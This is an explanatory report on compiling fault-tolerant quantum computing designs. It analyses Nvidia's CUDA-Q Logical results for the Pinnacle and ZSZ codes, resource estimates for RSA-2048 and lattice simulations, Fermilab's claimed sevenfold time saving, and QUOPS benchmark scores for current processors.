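Scheduling can also save time. The formula assumes that measurements run one after another, but the compiler can run measurements on separate groups of logical qubits at the same time. It can also check whether a rotation has worked while the magic engine prepares the next state. For L = 24, this scheduling cuts the running time by 19%. The ratio is still 1.230, which means that the rotations for that grid needed about 50% more work than the average.

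The designer can save some of this time by slightly changing the length of the simulation's steps, which changes the angles, while staying within the allowed error. McCaskey and colleagues suggest choosing a step length before compiling so that the angles take less time. They haven't reported how much time this would save, but the spread between grid sizes suggests that it could be substantial. The formula can't be used to find such angles, because it gives nearly the same time for all angles.

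### How much the agreement proves

The RSA-2048 result is good evidence that the compiler adds up a large design correctly. The Toffoli count comes from the program itself, and the compiler worked out the speed and size of a factory line by scheduling one in detail. The overlap between factories, lookups and additions would have been easy to get wrong, but the total shows no sign of that mistake.

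However, Nvidia's engineers took most of the design from Gidney and Ekerå, including the code distances, the number of factory lines, the grouping of bits and the timings. They say they didn't repeat the search that led to these settings. The factories make up about 4 million of the 19 million qubits. The remaining 15 million are the same in both totals, and the published code appears to define that part of the machine as a fixed number of patches. If so, that part matches only because both sides used the same number.

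The 0.02% difference is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate. Gidney and Ekerå call their results ballpark figures, and they warn that doubling or halving the hardware's error rate would change the qubit count by more than 10%. For essentially the same machine, a simplified calculation in their paper gives 23 million qubits and about seven hours per run, while the script gives 19 million qubits and five hours.

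Neither study tests whether the error-correcting codes are strong enough. This matters most for the factoring design, which has little margin. If logical errors in the surface code were twice as common as Gidney and Ekerå assume, they would ruin about 47% of runs instead of 27%. The compiled schedule would still show five hours per run, because it does not include the risk of failure.

The electron model has much more room for error. It needs a logical error rate well below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per qubit per cycle, and Webster and colleagues estimate 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for their code. Errors that rare can't be measured by simulation, so they simulated logical measurements on smaller codes, with distances of 4, 6 and 10, and extended a fitted curve to distance 24. The true rate could be thousands of times higher than the curve suggests without spoiling the calculation. A real machine would also need a faster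 decoder, which could be a bigger problem than the extrapolation.

A compiled schedule can also omit overhead that its hardware description leaves out. In the original Pinnacle design, the measurement gadgets connect to different parts of a block at different times, so a gadget's qubits might need links to any of the block's 510 data qubits. Superconducting chips can't do this because their wiring is fixed. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* solves the problem by keeping the gadgets in place and shifting the encoded data past them, using links that the code needs anyway.

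With the change, each processing block needs more gadgets and can use only half of its logical qubits for computing, because the other half serve as memory. Shifting the data adds four rounds to every logical cycle. For RSA-2048, the total rises from just under 100,000 physical qubits to about 120,000. The compiled study of the electron model treats each block as a unit of 1,620 qubits and doesn't include the wiring, so it could not have revealed this overhead. The four extra rounds alone would lengthen each logical cycle in that study by about 15%.

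The program may be inefficient too. Apel and colleagues rewrote the calculation for the electron model and roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates for L = 20. They also point out that several earlier estimates left out the extra operations needed to read off the energy. Two estimates that share such an omission would agree but both be too low. Estimates may also be too high. McCaskey and colleagues note that their limits on the simulation error may be too cautious, in which case fewer steps would be enough.

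According to the online article *Pinnacle Architecture*, Iceberg released version 1.2 of the architecture on 22 October 2026 and estimates that it could break RSA-2048 in 3.7 days with 72,000 qubits, or in five days with 99,000 qubits on superconducting chips. The compiled study describes the February version, so the team would have to compile the new one to find out whether its schedule has the same delays.

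Other researchers use the February formulas in their own comparisons. *Fast and Parallel High-Rate STAR Architecture for Megaquop Quantum Simulation* (2026), for example, sets the number of measurements on Pinnacle equal to the number of T gates plus the number of logical qubits. This is reasonable for comparing designs that differ by a factor of ten. But in the compiled study, delays and particular angles changed the running time by up to 38%, so such a formula can't reliably rank two designs whose running times differ by less than that.

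## What happens when one program is compiled for several error-correcting codes?

Fermilab hasn't published its comparison of designs in detail, and the closest published example comes from Nvidia. McCaskey and colleagues compiled one small program in four ways without changing it, using two codes and two sources of gadgets. The number of two-qubit operations used for logical measurements ranges from about 2,000 to nearly eight million across the four versions, but only two of them are similar enough for a fair comparison.

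### The program and its control

The program turns 20 logical qubits into ten entangled pairs. It prepares every qubit in the state |0⟩ and then makes a joint X measurement on qubits 0 and 1, on qubits 2 and 3, and so on up to 18 and 19. A result of 0 leaves a pair in the state |00⟩ + |11⟩, and a result of 1 leaves it in |00⟩ − |11⟩. After a 1, the program applies a phase flip to the pair's first qubit, which changes the minus sign to a plus. The program then returns the ten measurement results and discards the qubits.

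The results are random, so they are a poor test of the compiled circuit. The team also compiled a control program that prepares every qubit in |0⟩ + |1⟩ and leaves out the corrections. A joint X measurement of two qubits in that state always gives 0, so all ten results should be 0. In 256 simulated runs without noise, all four versions passed.

The control doesn't test the phase flips, and the main program discards its qubits before anyone can examine them. In a separate simulation of one version, the team examined the corrected pairs and found them all in the intended state.

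### A code from outside the compiler

Three of the four versions use the 100-qubit code from the CNOT example, which stores 20 logical qubits at distance 8. Storing 20 logical qubits in surface-code patches of the same distance would take 1,280 data qubits. The 100-qubit code belongs to the ZSZ family, which Hong designed mainly for machines with movable atoms or ions (*Quantum LDPC codes with design rate 1/5*, 2026).

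The name is short for "Z semidirect Z", a type of mathematical group. The 100 data qubits form five copies of a grid with five columns and four rows, and a few moves on the grid determine which nine qubits each check covers. One move is a step sideways. Another is a step up that also mirrors the row, so moving sideways and then up leads to a different place from moving up and then sideways. Hong proves that if the order of the moves made no difference, codes of this form would keep a low distance however large they grew. But the mirroring makes the connections between the qubits more complicated.

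Researchers supplied data for this code, including its checks, its logical operators and a description of each gadget. Each description covers the extra qubits, how they attach to the block, and the checks of the enlarged code. The researchers also supplied a "provider", a component that declares which logical operations it can carry out, on which codes and with what hardware. The compiler considers the provider's gadgets alongside its own and applies the same tests to both. The four versions use 31 gadgets in total, and every gadget passed the test of its logical operation.

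Hong works at Nvidia and is also an author of the compiler paper. Although the code came from outside the compiler, it came from within the company, so the study doesn't show how easily another organisation could add a code.

### How code surgery measures a pair

A joint X measurement on two of these logical qubits involves up to 20 physical qubits, because each logical X operator covers ten. Measuring them all with one large check would need a long circuit in which errors could spread. *QGPU* (2026) identifies the main technical challenge as obtaining the result using only small checks. Code surgery does this, as in the CNOT example, by temporarily attaching extra qubits and measuring the checks of the enlarged code. When the machine combines the results of the new checks, their effects on the extra qubits cancel, leaving the result of the joint measurement.

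*Parallel Logical Measurements via Quantum Code Surgery* (2025) explains that the method works for any code with sparse checks. For a single pair of logical qubits, the gadget is a network with ten points for each logical qubit, one for every physical qubit in its X operator. Each line in the network is an extra qubit. Each group of ten points has 15 lines within it, and eight more connect the two groups, so the gadget uses 38 extra qubits. The machine can reuse this design for any pair.

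Measuring all ten pairs at once is harder because the logical operators overlap. In this code, 20 of the data qubits each belong to nine logical X operators. *Parsimonious Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Code Surgery* (2026) describes such overlap as an intrinsic property of codes that combine many logical qubits with a high distance. The team's parallel gadget keeps the ten results separate with only 50 extra qubits, but it works for just one way of pairing the qubits. There are about 655 million ways to pair 20 qubits. The compiler can't design a parallel gadget for a new pairing, so it has to measure the pairs one at a time unless a researcher supplies another gadget.

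### The four versions

The first three versions use the ZSZ code, and the fourth uses the main code of Pinnacle, the architecture from the electron study:

- **ZSZ, parallel** measures all ten pairs at once with the special gadget.
- **ZSZ, serial** measures one pair at a time with the reusable gadget.
- **ZSZ, Pinnacle gadgets** also measures one pair at a time, but Pinnacle's provider builds the gadgets, using the method it uses for its own codes.
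- **Pinnacle code** stores 16 logical qubits in 510 physical ones at distance 24. The program needs 20 logical qubits, so they occupy two blocks.

The table includes the two-qubit operations in the joint measurements but not those that prepare the logical qubits. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, counting each operation as one step. Peak concurrency is the largest number of physical qubits active in any one step.

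| Version | Two-qubit operations | Depth | Peak concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSZ, parallel | 2,030 | 135 | 215 |
| ZSZ, serial | 17,120 | 660 | 165 |
| ZSZ, Pinnacle gadgets | 62,087 | 67,432 | 100 |
| Pinnacle code | 7,848,896 | 6,569,447 | 1,210 |

### Parallel against serial

The first two versions can be compared fairly because they use the same code, preparation circuit and rules for scheduling checks, and differ only in whether they measure the pairs together or one at a time. The parallel version needs about 8.4 times fewer two-qubit operations and has about a fifth of the depth, but its peak qubit use is 30% higher.

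The serial version takes 1,712 two-qubit operations per pair, so measuring all ten pairs together takes only about 19% more operations than measuring one. Most of the work in surgery doesn't depend on the number of pairs. For example, after each measurement the machine repeats all 80 checks of the original code, which takes 720 operations at nine qubits per check. The parallel version does this once instead of ten times.

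A fault-tolerant machine would also have to repeat the checks of the enlarged code. If it measured them eight times instead of once, the parallel version would still need about 7.7 times fewer operations than the serial one.

Parallel gadgets don't always add so few qubits. Hong also designed one that measures eight logical qubits at once in a larger ZSZ code. It adds 1,232 qubits, not counting those that measure the checks, while a gadget for one logical qubit adds 26. Hong chose the parallel design because it is easy to explain, and says that several copies of the small gadget would add far fewer qubits. A designer who tried only this parallel gadget could wrongly conclude that parallel measurement is wasteful.

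### Why the Pinnacle results aren't comparable

Pinnacle's gadgets on the ZSZ code have about 100 times the depth of the serial version, but most of this comes from the compiler's current scheduling, which measures their checks one after another through a single extra qubit. The ZSZ gadgets measure many checks at once. The depth of 67,432 is slightly higher than the total number of two-qubit operations, including preparation. Measuring one check at a time also gives this version the lowest peak concurrency, although its gadgets occupy more than 100 qubits.

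A better schedule would reduce the depth but not the operation count of 62,087. Part of that count comes from using three rounds of checks per measurement instead of two. An extra round would increase the serial version's count by roughly half, to about 26,000, so the rest presumably comes from the gadgets themselves. McCaskey and colleagues don't treat either ratio as a measure of how good Pinnacle's method is.

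The version with Pinnacle's own code differs in even more ways, with two much larger blocks and a 26-round procedure. Its higher distance should also protect the data far better, since it can correct any eleven errors, compared with three for the ZSZ code. The table lists the resources this protection requires but not how well it works, so readers can't tell from it which code would be better for a particular application.

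The depth of 6.6 million steps is also misleading as an estimate of running time. Ten joint measurements take 260 rounds, so the compiled version averages about 25,000 steps per round, probably because it also measures checks one at a time. Webster and colleagues allow one microsecond for a whole round. Combining the depth from one study with the step time from the other could therefore greatly overestimate the running time.

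### What the counts leave out

None of the simulations included noise, so the study gives no logical error rates. As in the CNOT example, the circuits aren't fault-tolerant and have no certified distance. For Pinnacle's gadgets, even the distance of the enlarged codes is unknown. The program also uses no magic states, which can account for most of the resources a useful application needs.

The team again assumed that any two qubits can interact directly. Most data qubits in the ZSZ code take part in six checks, but a fifth of them take part in twelve. On a chip with fixed wiring, each qubit in that fifth would need twelve permanent links, plus any needed for surgery, compared with at most eight in *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight*. The ZSZ code might therefore need changes or be impractical on such a chip.

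Movable atoms avoid the wiring problem, but moving them takes time. For the ZSZ codes that Hong studied in detail, rearranging the atoms for one round of checks would take about 30 to 60 milliseconds with present hardware. The parallel version has two rounds and the serial version has 20. If the enlarged codes need similar movements, the measurements would take roughly 0.1 seconds in parallel and one second in series. That would make the parallel version about ten times faster, rather than the five times expected from the depths.

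### Computing time and people's time

McCaskey and colleagues also found that compiling from P0 to P3 took between 3.2 and 17.3 seconds for the three ZSZ versions and about 567 seconds for the Pinnacle code. The whole run also includes scheduling, resource estimates, gadget tests and simulation.

| Version | Compiling | Testing the gadgets | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSZ, parallel | 4.7 s | 0.5 s | 5.6 s |
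| ZSZ, serial | 17.3 s | 4.1 s | 24.5 s |
| ZSZ, Pinnacle gadgets | 3.2 s | 3.7 s | 15.8 s |
| Pinnacle code | 567 s | 961 s | 1,848 s |

The Pinnacle code took about half an hour and 13 gigabytes of memory. Testing its ten gadgets, each of which acts on two 510-qubit blocks, took more than half of that time. These figures come from single runs on one computer, so they give only a rough idea of the software's speed.

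A researcher could run a hundred designs as demanding as the largest one in a little over two days on one machine. Once a code is in the library, switching to it can be as simple as changing one setting in the machine description and recompiling. If such a comparison takes weeks, people probably spend most of that time preparing the inputs and checking the results.

In this study, someone had to find the code, work out its logical operators, design the gadgets and verify the distances of the enlarged codes. Someone also had to notice that Pinnacle's gadgets used a different schedule. Otherwise, the hundredfold difference in depth might have been mistaken for a real difference between the two methods. The compiler's records make such causes easier to trace, but a person still has to decide whether a comparison is fair.

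This inference is limited because the program is tiny, and because simulating noise to find very low logical error rates can take far more computing than compiling does. McCaskey and colleagues also don't report how long people spent preparing the four versions, or how long the same comparison would have taken with separate tools.

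## What did Fermilab do, and how well supported is the sevenfold saving?

In three weeks, Fermilab's researchers checked earlier results and compared resource estimates for different designs. Nvidia presents this as a sevenfold speedup over the roughly five months Grassellino would have expected it to take. A large saving is plausible for a group that would otherwise have had to write its own tools. But Fermilab and Nvidia have published too little about the work for anyone else to check the five-month estimate.

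### What is on record

The public account of the study is a few sentences in Nvidia's announcement, including the quotation from Grassellino. Nvidia calls the study "early work" that turned complicated designs into a "repeatable and verifiable computational workflow". It doesn't name the application, the codes, the hardware or the earlier results that Fermilab checked. It also doesn't give any of the resulting estimates or say how many people took part.

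As of early December 2026, there appears to be no page, talk or paper from Fermilab or SQMS that fills these gaps. The compiler paper doesn't fill them either. All eleven authors work at Nvidia, and McCaskey and colleagues don't mention Fermilab in their evaluation, conclusion or acknowledgments.

Nvidia announced Fermilab's result on the day it released the software, so the researchers must have had an earlier version. They compared several error-correction schemes, and Nvidia's comparison of one program across several codes used research features that the September release lacked. Fermilab may therefore have had features, or help from Nvidia's engineers, that a group downloading the public release would not get.

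### What an estimate for particle physics involves

Physicists at Fermilab want to use quantum computers to simulate the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. In *Primitive Quantum Gates for an SU(3) Discrete Subgroup*, Gustafson, Lamm and colleagues (2026) estimated the computing resources needed for one such simulation. Three of the four researchers are at Fermilab, and SQMS funded part of the work. Nothing links their paper to the three-week study, but it illustrates the steps from a physics question to an estimate of how many qubits are needed.

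The simulation would help determine the shear viscosity of a fluid of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Shear viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists when its layers slide past one another. The program divides space into a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points and follows the field on the links between neighbouring points for 50 time steps. There are three links per point, or 3,000 in total. The field on a link can take infinitely many values, so the team replaces them with a fixed set of 648, which fits into 11 qubits. The field alone therefore needs 33,000 logical qubits.

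The number of T gates follows from the team's formulas:

1. In each time step, a link needs about 93,300 T gates for operations that the machine can perform exactly. It also needs 877 rotations that the machine can only approximate.
2. Over 3,000 links and 50 steps, that makes about 132 million rotations. The team allows a total approximation error of 10⁻⁸, so each rotation must be accurate to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.
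3. At this accuracy, a rotation takes about 71 T gates on average, which adds about 62,100 per link per step.
4. The total is about 155,400 T gates per link per step, or 23 billion for the whole simulation.

Equations that reduce the errors caused by the grid raise the total to 68 billion. An earlier study used the same equations with only 108 field values instead of 648 and needed 12 billion. Gustafson and colleagues also considered hardware that combines qubits with qutrits, which have three basic states instead of two. That version needs 55 to 90 times as many resource-intensive gates, so it would be worthwhile only if each gate took roughly one-hundredth of the resources of a T gate.

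Choices at this stage can matter far more than the choice of error-correcting code. The new estimate of 23 billion T gates is roughly 38 orders of magnitude below an earlier one by Kan and Nam, who represented the field differently. The new total leaves out preparing the hot starting state, and the simulation contains no quarks.

According to *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026), researchers measure how demanding an algorithm is by counting "hard" operations such as T gates, but new machine designs could change which operations are hard. Gustafson and colleagues report their result in gates, and that result must still be converted into qubits and days of running time for a particular machine.

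The Pinnacle design from the electron study can be used for a rough first attempt. It stores 16 logical qubits in a block of 1,620 physical qubits, so 33,000 logical qubits need about 3.3 million physical qubits. One magic engine produces a usable magic state every 28.9 microseconds on average, so it needs nearly eight days to produce 23 billion.

This first attempt wouldn't work. In the electron study, McCaskey and colleagues set the magic engine's target error rate at one in a billion. That is low enough for 7.4 million magic states, but about 23 of 23 billion would be faulty. Even with perfect magic states, the code's estimated error rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per logical qubit per cycle would spoil almost 30% of runs. A designer would need a better magic engine, and might also choose a stronger code or run several engines at once to shorten the calculation. Each change would require another pass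 through the codesign loop.

Nvidia describes Fermilab's work as this kind of comparison, across several codes and types of hardware. The work could plausibly take months if a group first had to write the software for it.

### Five months of what?

Descriptions of the saving differ, even within Nvidia's announcement. News reports added more versions, including one from ExecutiveBiz, a US trade site, and one from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *輝達擴展 CUDA-Q 搶攻容錯量子運算 開發時間由5個月縮至3周*.

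| Source | What the five months refers to |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, summary | "architecture development" |
| Nvidia, main text | "algorithm development" |
| Grassellino, quoted by Nvidia | "building specialized infrastructure" |
| Stanciuc, headline | "design work" |
| ExecutiveBiz | Developing and assessing fault-tolerant algorithms |
| 聯合新聞網, main text | Research that used to require building specialised infrastructure |

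An architecture is the design of a machine, and an algorithm is the method a program follows. Infrastructure here presumably means the software that researchers have to build before they can study either. Grassellino is the only person quoted who works at the laboratory, and her wording is the most specific. She says CUDA-Q Logical spared Fermilab months of building tools. She doesn't say that her team invented an algorithm or designed a complete machine in three weeks.

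Her sentence is still ambiguous, because the five months could cover the whole project, including the comparison of designs, or only the construction of the tools. If they cover only the tools, the whole project would have taken more than five months the old way, and the saving would be more than sevenfold.

People also stated the estimate more firmly as they repeated it. Grassellino said that the work "would have typically taken" about five months. Stanciuc keeps this conditional in the article, but its headline states that the software cut the work from five months to three weeks, as if both had been measured. The Taiwanese report describes research that needed about five months in the past, which readers could take to mean that Fermilab had done the same job before. They could make the same mistake with Nvidia's own phrase, "from five months to three weeks".

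The sevenfold figure is arithmetically correct, since five months is about 21.7 weeks, or 7.2 times three weeks. But both durations are round numbers. If "five months" means 4.5 to 5.5 months and "three weeks" means 2.5 to 3.5 weeks, the ratio could be anywhere from 5.6 to 9.6. That range accounts only for rounding, and the estimate itself could be off by much more.

### Weak points in the comparison

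The five months and three weeks are calendar time, which may not reflect the amount of work. One person working for five months puts in about 21.7 person-weeks, and seven people working for three weeks put in 21. If the team sizes had differed that much, the software would have saved almost no labour. Nothing suggests they did, but nobody can convert the saving into effort or money without knowing how many people worked and for how many hours.

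The saving also depends on what CUDA-Q Logical is compared with. Grassellino compares it with building specialised infrastructure, but a laboratory could also start with existing estimators and compilers. If the study covered only the surface code, a service such as 1QBit's might have done much of the work, in which case the fair baseline would be shorter than five months. If it included new qLDPC codes, Fermilab would probably have had to write a lot of software itself. Neither organisation has named the codes, so it is unclear which case applies.

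The five-month estimate is based on past experience and may also be out of date, because AI assistants may now speed up the writing of research software. Gustafson and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to help implement their circuits and draft their paper. With such help, a team starting from nothing in late 2026 might need less than five months. But people often underestimate how long software will take to build, so the true figure could just as well be higher.

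The two approaches might not produce equally good results. A laboratory's own tools can account for the specifics of its hardware, such as the time needed to move data across a chip or the effect of noise on a particular circuit. McCaskey and colleagues say that their physical schedules still need to account for routing and for faults that spread within a circuit. If Fermilab's five-month version would have covered these and its three-week version did not, part of the saving came from leaving out that work.

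Some of Fermilab's work was also checking earlier results, which is usually faster than producing them because someone has already chosen the settings and found which approaches fail. The typical time for an original study would therefore be too long a baseline for this part of the work.

Nvidia named six users but reported a time saving for only one, Fermilab. Companies tend to advertise their best case, so Fermilab's sevenfold saving is weak evidence that other users would save as much.

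### Would later studies save as much?

Most of the saving comes from not having to build tools, but it still counts because shared software is meant to spare each laboratory that work. Wheatley calls the time saved the software's biggest advantage. The estimate comes from the head of a centre that studies quantum hardware and applications, who is better placed than most outsiders to know how long such projects take. The explanation also makes sense, because researchers have had to connect separate tools by hand, and Nvidia's test programs compiled in seconds or minutes.

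A group might not save as much time on its next study. A laboratory that had spent five months building tools could reuse them, so a second study would be much quicker even without CUDA-Q Logical. But if the second study involved a new type of code or machine, the old tools might be of little use.

As an invented example, suppose that building the tools takes 19 weeks and each study then takes 2.7 weeks, so the first study takes 21.7 weeks in total. Suppose also that a team using CUDA-Q Logical spends one week learning the software and then two weeks on each study.

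| | Own tools, reused | Own tools, rebuilt each time | CUDA-Q Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 21.7 weeks | 21.7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Five studies | 32.5 weeks | 108.5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Saving over five studies | 3.0 times | 9.9 times | |

The first study takes about one-seventh as long in both cases. Over five studies, the saving falls to threefold if the laboratory can reuse its own tools and rises to almost tenfold if it has to rebuild them. Real projects probably fall between the two. CUDA-Q Logical should save the most time for groups that often switch codes or hardware, although someone still has to supply any code or gadget that the library doesn't contain.

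The sevenfold figure also leaves out the time Nvidia's engineers spent writing the software. This is reasonable for Fermilab, which didn't do that work, but the total saving across the field depends on how many groups use the software and how much of their work it replaces.

### How to measure the saving

A proper test would begin with a fixed task, such as estimating the qubits and running time of a known algorithm for three codes and two types of hardware, with the same error rates and allowed risk of failure for every team. The organisers should choose a case without a published answer, such as a new grid size for the electron model, so that nobody can work backwards from the result. They would also need to check the finished designs, because producing a wrong estimate quickly doesn't save time.

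Some teams would use CUDA-Q Logical, and others would use their usual tools, including existing estimators and AI assistants. Assigning teams at random would keep the most experienced ones from ending up in one group. Everyone would log their hours, with separate entries for learning the software, writing code, preparing inputs, running calculations and checking results. Any help from Nvidia's engineers would also count.

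Testing for a sevenfold saving wouldn't need many teams. If four teams used CUDA-Q Logical, four didn't, and the software made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four teams using it would finish before any of the others. The test could stop after nine weeks. If the first group had finished in about three weeks and nobody in the second had finished by then, the saving would be at least threefold. This would take up to 48 team-weeks, compared with about 99 if the second group needed the full 21.7 weeks. Giving the same teams a second task would then show how much of the saving remains once everyone has working tools.

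Fermilab could provide useful evidence with much less effort by publishing the task, the size of the team, the hours worked and the help it received, along with similar records from an older project. It could also publish the builds that CUDA-Q Logical produced, so that other groups could inspect the designs and recompile them if they had the same version of the software. This would establish what Fermilab accomplished in the three weeks, though it wouldn't prove the five-month figure.

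### Fermilab's later plans

The platform that IBM, Fermilab and Nvidia announced in November 2026 should give the laboratory more reason to do such studies. The partners plan to explore how several quantum processors can work together, and Fermilab and IBM want to find out what calculations of the strong force, neutrino interactions and atomic nuclei would require. Grassellino called the platform a step towards a quantum computing facility that the Department of Energy would open to outside researchers. The announcement doesn't mention CUDA-Q Logical or give new figures for time saved.

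## How far are these designs from machines that exist?

The electron model that Nvidia's engineers compiled needs 59,490 physical qubits. The largest of four leading processors that Sandia National Laboratories and its partners tested in 2026 has 156. The best of the four could reliably run test programs of about 1,500 operations, and breaking RSA-2048 would take programs more than 100,000 times larger. Better error-correcting codes reduce the number of qubits a design needs, and Iceberg Quantum and Infleqtion reported such reductions around the time Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical.

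### Diraq's silicon qubits

Diraq stores qubits in the spins of electrons in silicon and wants to make its chips with standard semiconductor manufacturing. Iceberg modeled 1,000 logical qubits on 150,000 of Diraq's physical qubits, or 150 physical qubits per logical qubit. Diraq had planned to use the surface code, with around 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Nvidia describes the new total as "roughly 10x fewer", which implies an earlier total of about 1.5 million, presumably including factories and routing space.

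*A scalable dense silicon qubit architecture with logical operations* (2026) uses error rates and timings already demonstrated in silicon to estimate that the surface code needs a distance of at least 21 to keep logical errors below 10⁻¹⁰ per round. A surface-code patch of that distance has 881 physical qubits.

The new figure is harder to check because NVIDIA gives no error rate, code or pattern of connections for the Diraq model, and neither Iceberg nor Diraq appears to have published the model in detail. Webster and colleagues designed Iceberg's Pinnacle architecture for an error rate of 0.1%. If the Diraq model uses Pinnacle's blocks, 1,000 logical qubits would need 63 of them, or about 102,000 physical qubits. That would leave about 48,000 for making magic states and for other equipment. Noisier qubits would require a stronger code and more physical qubits in total.

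qLDPC codes often need long-range connections, which are a problem too. *Syndrome extraction for quantum LDPC codes in silicon* (2026) explores working around this by moving the check qubits across the chip or by linking distant parts of the machine through entanglement. Either method takes time and can add errors, which an estimate for silicon needs to include.

The 150,000-qubit machine is also a target for 2029. Diraq hopes to follow it by 2031 with more than two million physical qubits and more than 10,000 logical ones. Diraq already has a silicon processor, which it calibrates with Nvidia's AI models, but neither company's announcement gives the number of qubits in it.

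Diraq is aiming for a million error-corrected operations per minute. At that rate, the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's program for breaking RSA-2048 would take about four and a half days, if each gate counted as one operation. But the program needs about 1,400 logical qubits, more than the 2029 machine would have.

### Infleqtion's code

Infleqtion, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, reported a code with about six data qubits per logical qubit, not counting the qubits that measure the checks. A code with n data qubits and k logical qubits has n − k independent checks, so this one has about five per logical qubit. If every check has its own qubit, the total is about 11 physical qubits per logical qubit.

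Computing takes more qubits than storage. Pinnacle's main code has about 32 data qubits per logical qubit, but a complete processing block takes about 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, not counting magic state factories. Infleqtion gave a range of 15 to 150 physical qubits per logical qubit for the codes in its software library, depending on the implementation.

A low ratio also doesn't show how well a code protects its data. The "iceberg" code, which is not a product of Iceberg Quantum, always needs just two more physical qubits than it stores logical ones. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) explains that this code can detect any single-qubit error. It can't correct the error, so the machine has to discard any run in which it detects one.

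Infleqtion's code had not yet run on hardware in September, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion qLDPC NVIDIA CUDA-Q Logical*.

### How QUOPS measures a quantum computer

Sandia developed a benchmark called QUOPS ("quantum universal operation performance system"), which measures how large a program a quantum computer can run before errors spoil the result. Nvidia made a version available in CUDA-Q. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and its first results.

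Each test circuit alternates layers that rotate every qubit by a random angle with layers that apply CNOT gates to pairs of qubits. Simulations of electrons and other quantum systems use many such rotations, so a machine that passes the test should be able to run a simulation of similar size.

The size of a circuit is the number of rotations plus twice the number of CNOTs. On 16 qubits, one pair of layers has 16 rotations and eight CNOTs, which adds 32 to the size. A circuit with 47 such pairs has a size of 1,504.

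Large circuits of this kind are too hard to simulate on an ordinary computer, so the researchers can't check their output against a known answer. They instead use "mirror" circuits, which perform a computation and then undo it, so the machine should end in a known state. The team measures errors in that state to see how much noise built up and to estimate the circuit's polarization, which is 1 for a perfect run and 0 if noise has erased the result. A circuit size passes if the average polarization is at least 1/√e, or about 0.61, with 95% confidence.

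The QUOPS score is the size of the largest circuit that passes, but a circuit on w qubits counts only if its size is between w² and w³. With six qubits, for example, the size must be between 36 and 216. This rule excludes very long circuits on a few qubits and very short ones on many qubits, both of which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently.

A second figure, the QUOPS rate, measures speed. It falls if the machine has to discard runs or repeat them to compensate for noise.

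### Results for Google, IBM and Quantinuum

The first four rows of the table are for circuits that run directly on physical qubits. The last row is for an error-corrected version on one of the same machines.

| Processor | Physical qubits | QUOPS score | Qubits in the top circuit | QUOPS per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
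| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |
| Helios-1, error-corrected | 98 | 40 | 4 logical | 4.9 |

None of the machines reached its top score with more than 16 qubits, so most of their qubits didn't contribute to it. On Google's and IBM's superconducting chips, a CNOT between distant qubits takes extra operations, which add errors. Quantinuum's machines move charged atoms and can bring any two together. These machines score about six or seven times higher but run far more slowly.

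Willow's 216 is exactly the limit for six qubits. To score higher, it would have to pass with at least seven.

The scores can rise if users accept more runs. Helios can detect when an atom leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1, and discarding those runs raises its score to 1,824. With a much lower pass mark of 1% polarization, its score rises to about 20,000, but extracting a result could take 10,000 times as many samples. At that setting Helios performs less than one operation every three seconds, and the team extrapolated part of the result from smaller circuits.

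Quantinuum staff co-wrote the paper, and a team that knows a machine well may get better results from it through tuning. Tuning seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the circuits clearly suit machines that can connect any two qubits.

### Why error correction lowered the score

For the error-corrected test, the team used the seven-qubit Steane code, which has a distance of 3. They encoded up to eight logical qubits on Helios and scored 40 with four. Without error correction, the machine scored almost 38 times higher and ran about 60 times faster.

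A physical qubit on Helios can rotate by any angle directly, but an encoded one has to approximate the rotation with Clifford and T gates, which requires magic states from other blocks. The checks add more operations, any of which can fail. A distance-3 code can correct only one error per block, so in this test it removed fewer errors than the extra operations introduced.

Proctor and colleagues chose the code for its simplicity and say Helios could do better with denser codes or cleaner magic states. Other experiments at Quantinuum support this. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* reports that encoded qubits outperformed bare ones in tests with up to 94 logical qubits in iceberg codes and up to 48 in codes that can also correct errors.

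Those experiments discarded runs in which the checks found certain errors, and some of their circuits were only partly fault-tolerant, so a single fault could still do damage. In the QUOPS test, the team required protection against any single fault. Encoding can therefore already help with some tasks, but it does not yet let a machine run larger general-purpose programs than it could without encoding.

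### When error correction should pay off

Without error correction, adding qubits soon stops raising the score. The limit is about 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate of physical operations. At an error rate of 0.1% this is 500, and the extra operations needed on a flat chip lower it to about 330. Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if any uncorrected machine scored far above 10,000.

They project that a machine with 20 to 30 logical qubits, built from 1,000 to 5,000 physical qubits, could comfortably pass that mark. The scoring rule requires at least 22 logical qubits, because 21³ is only 9,261.

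The projection seems to depend on very good hardware. The team modelled two kinds of machine:

- A flat chip with an error rate of 0.1% scores about 2,000 with 5,000 physical qubits and 270,000 with 50,000.
- A machine that can connect any two qubits, with an error rate of 0.01% for two-qubit gates and 0.001% for others, scores up to 2.2 million with 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits.

The flat chip reaches only 2,000 with 5,000 qubits, so the machine that passes 10,000 with the same number of qubits must be closer to the second kind. It would need at least ten times as many qubits as Helios, and probably lower error rates too.

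Useful programs are much larger still. One run of Gidney's program for RSA-2048 has about 700 million Toffoli gates. Proctor and colleagues count each as four T gates and work out which QUOPS circuit would need equally reliable T gates, which gives a score of 250 million. For FeMoco, a metal cluster that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia, they get 340 million. The best machine they project would have less than 1% of the RSA-2048 score.

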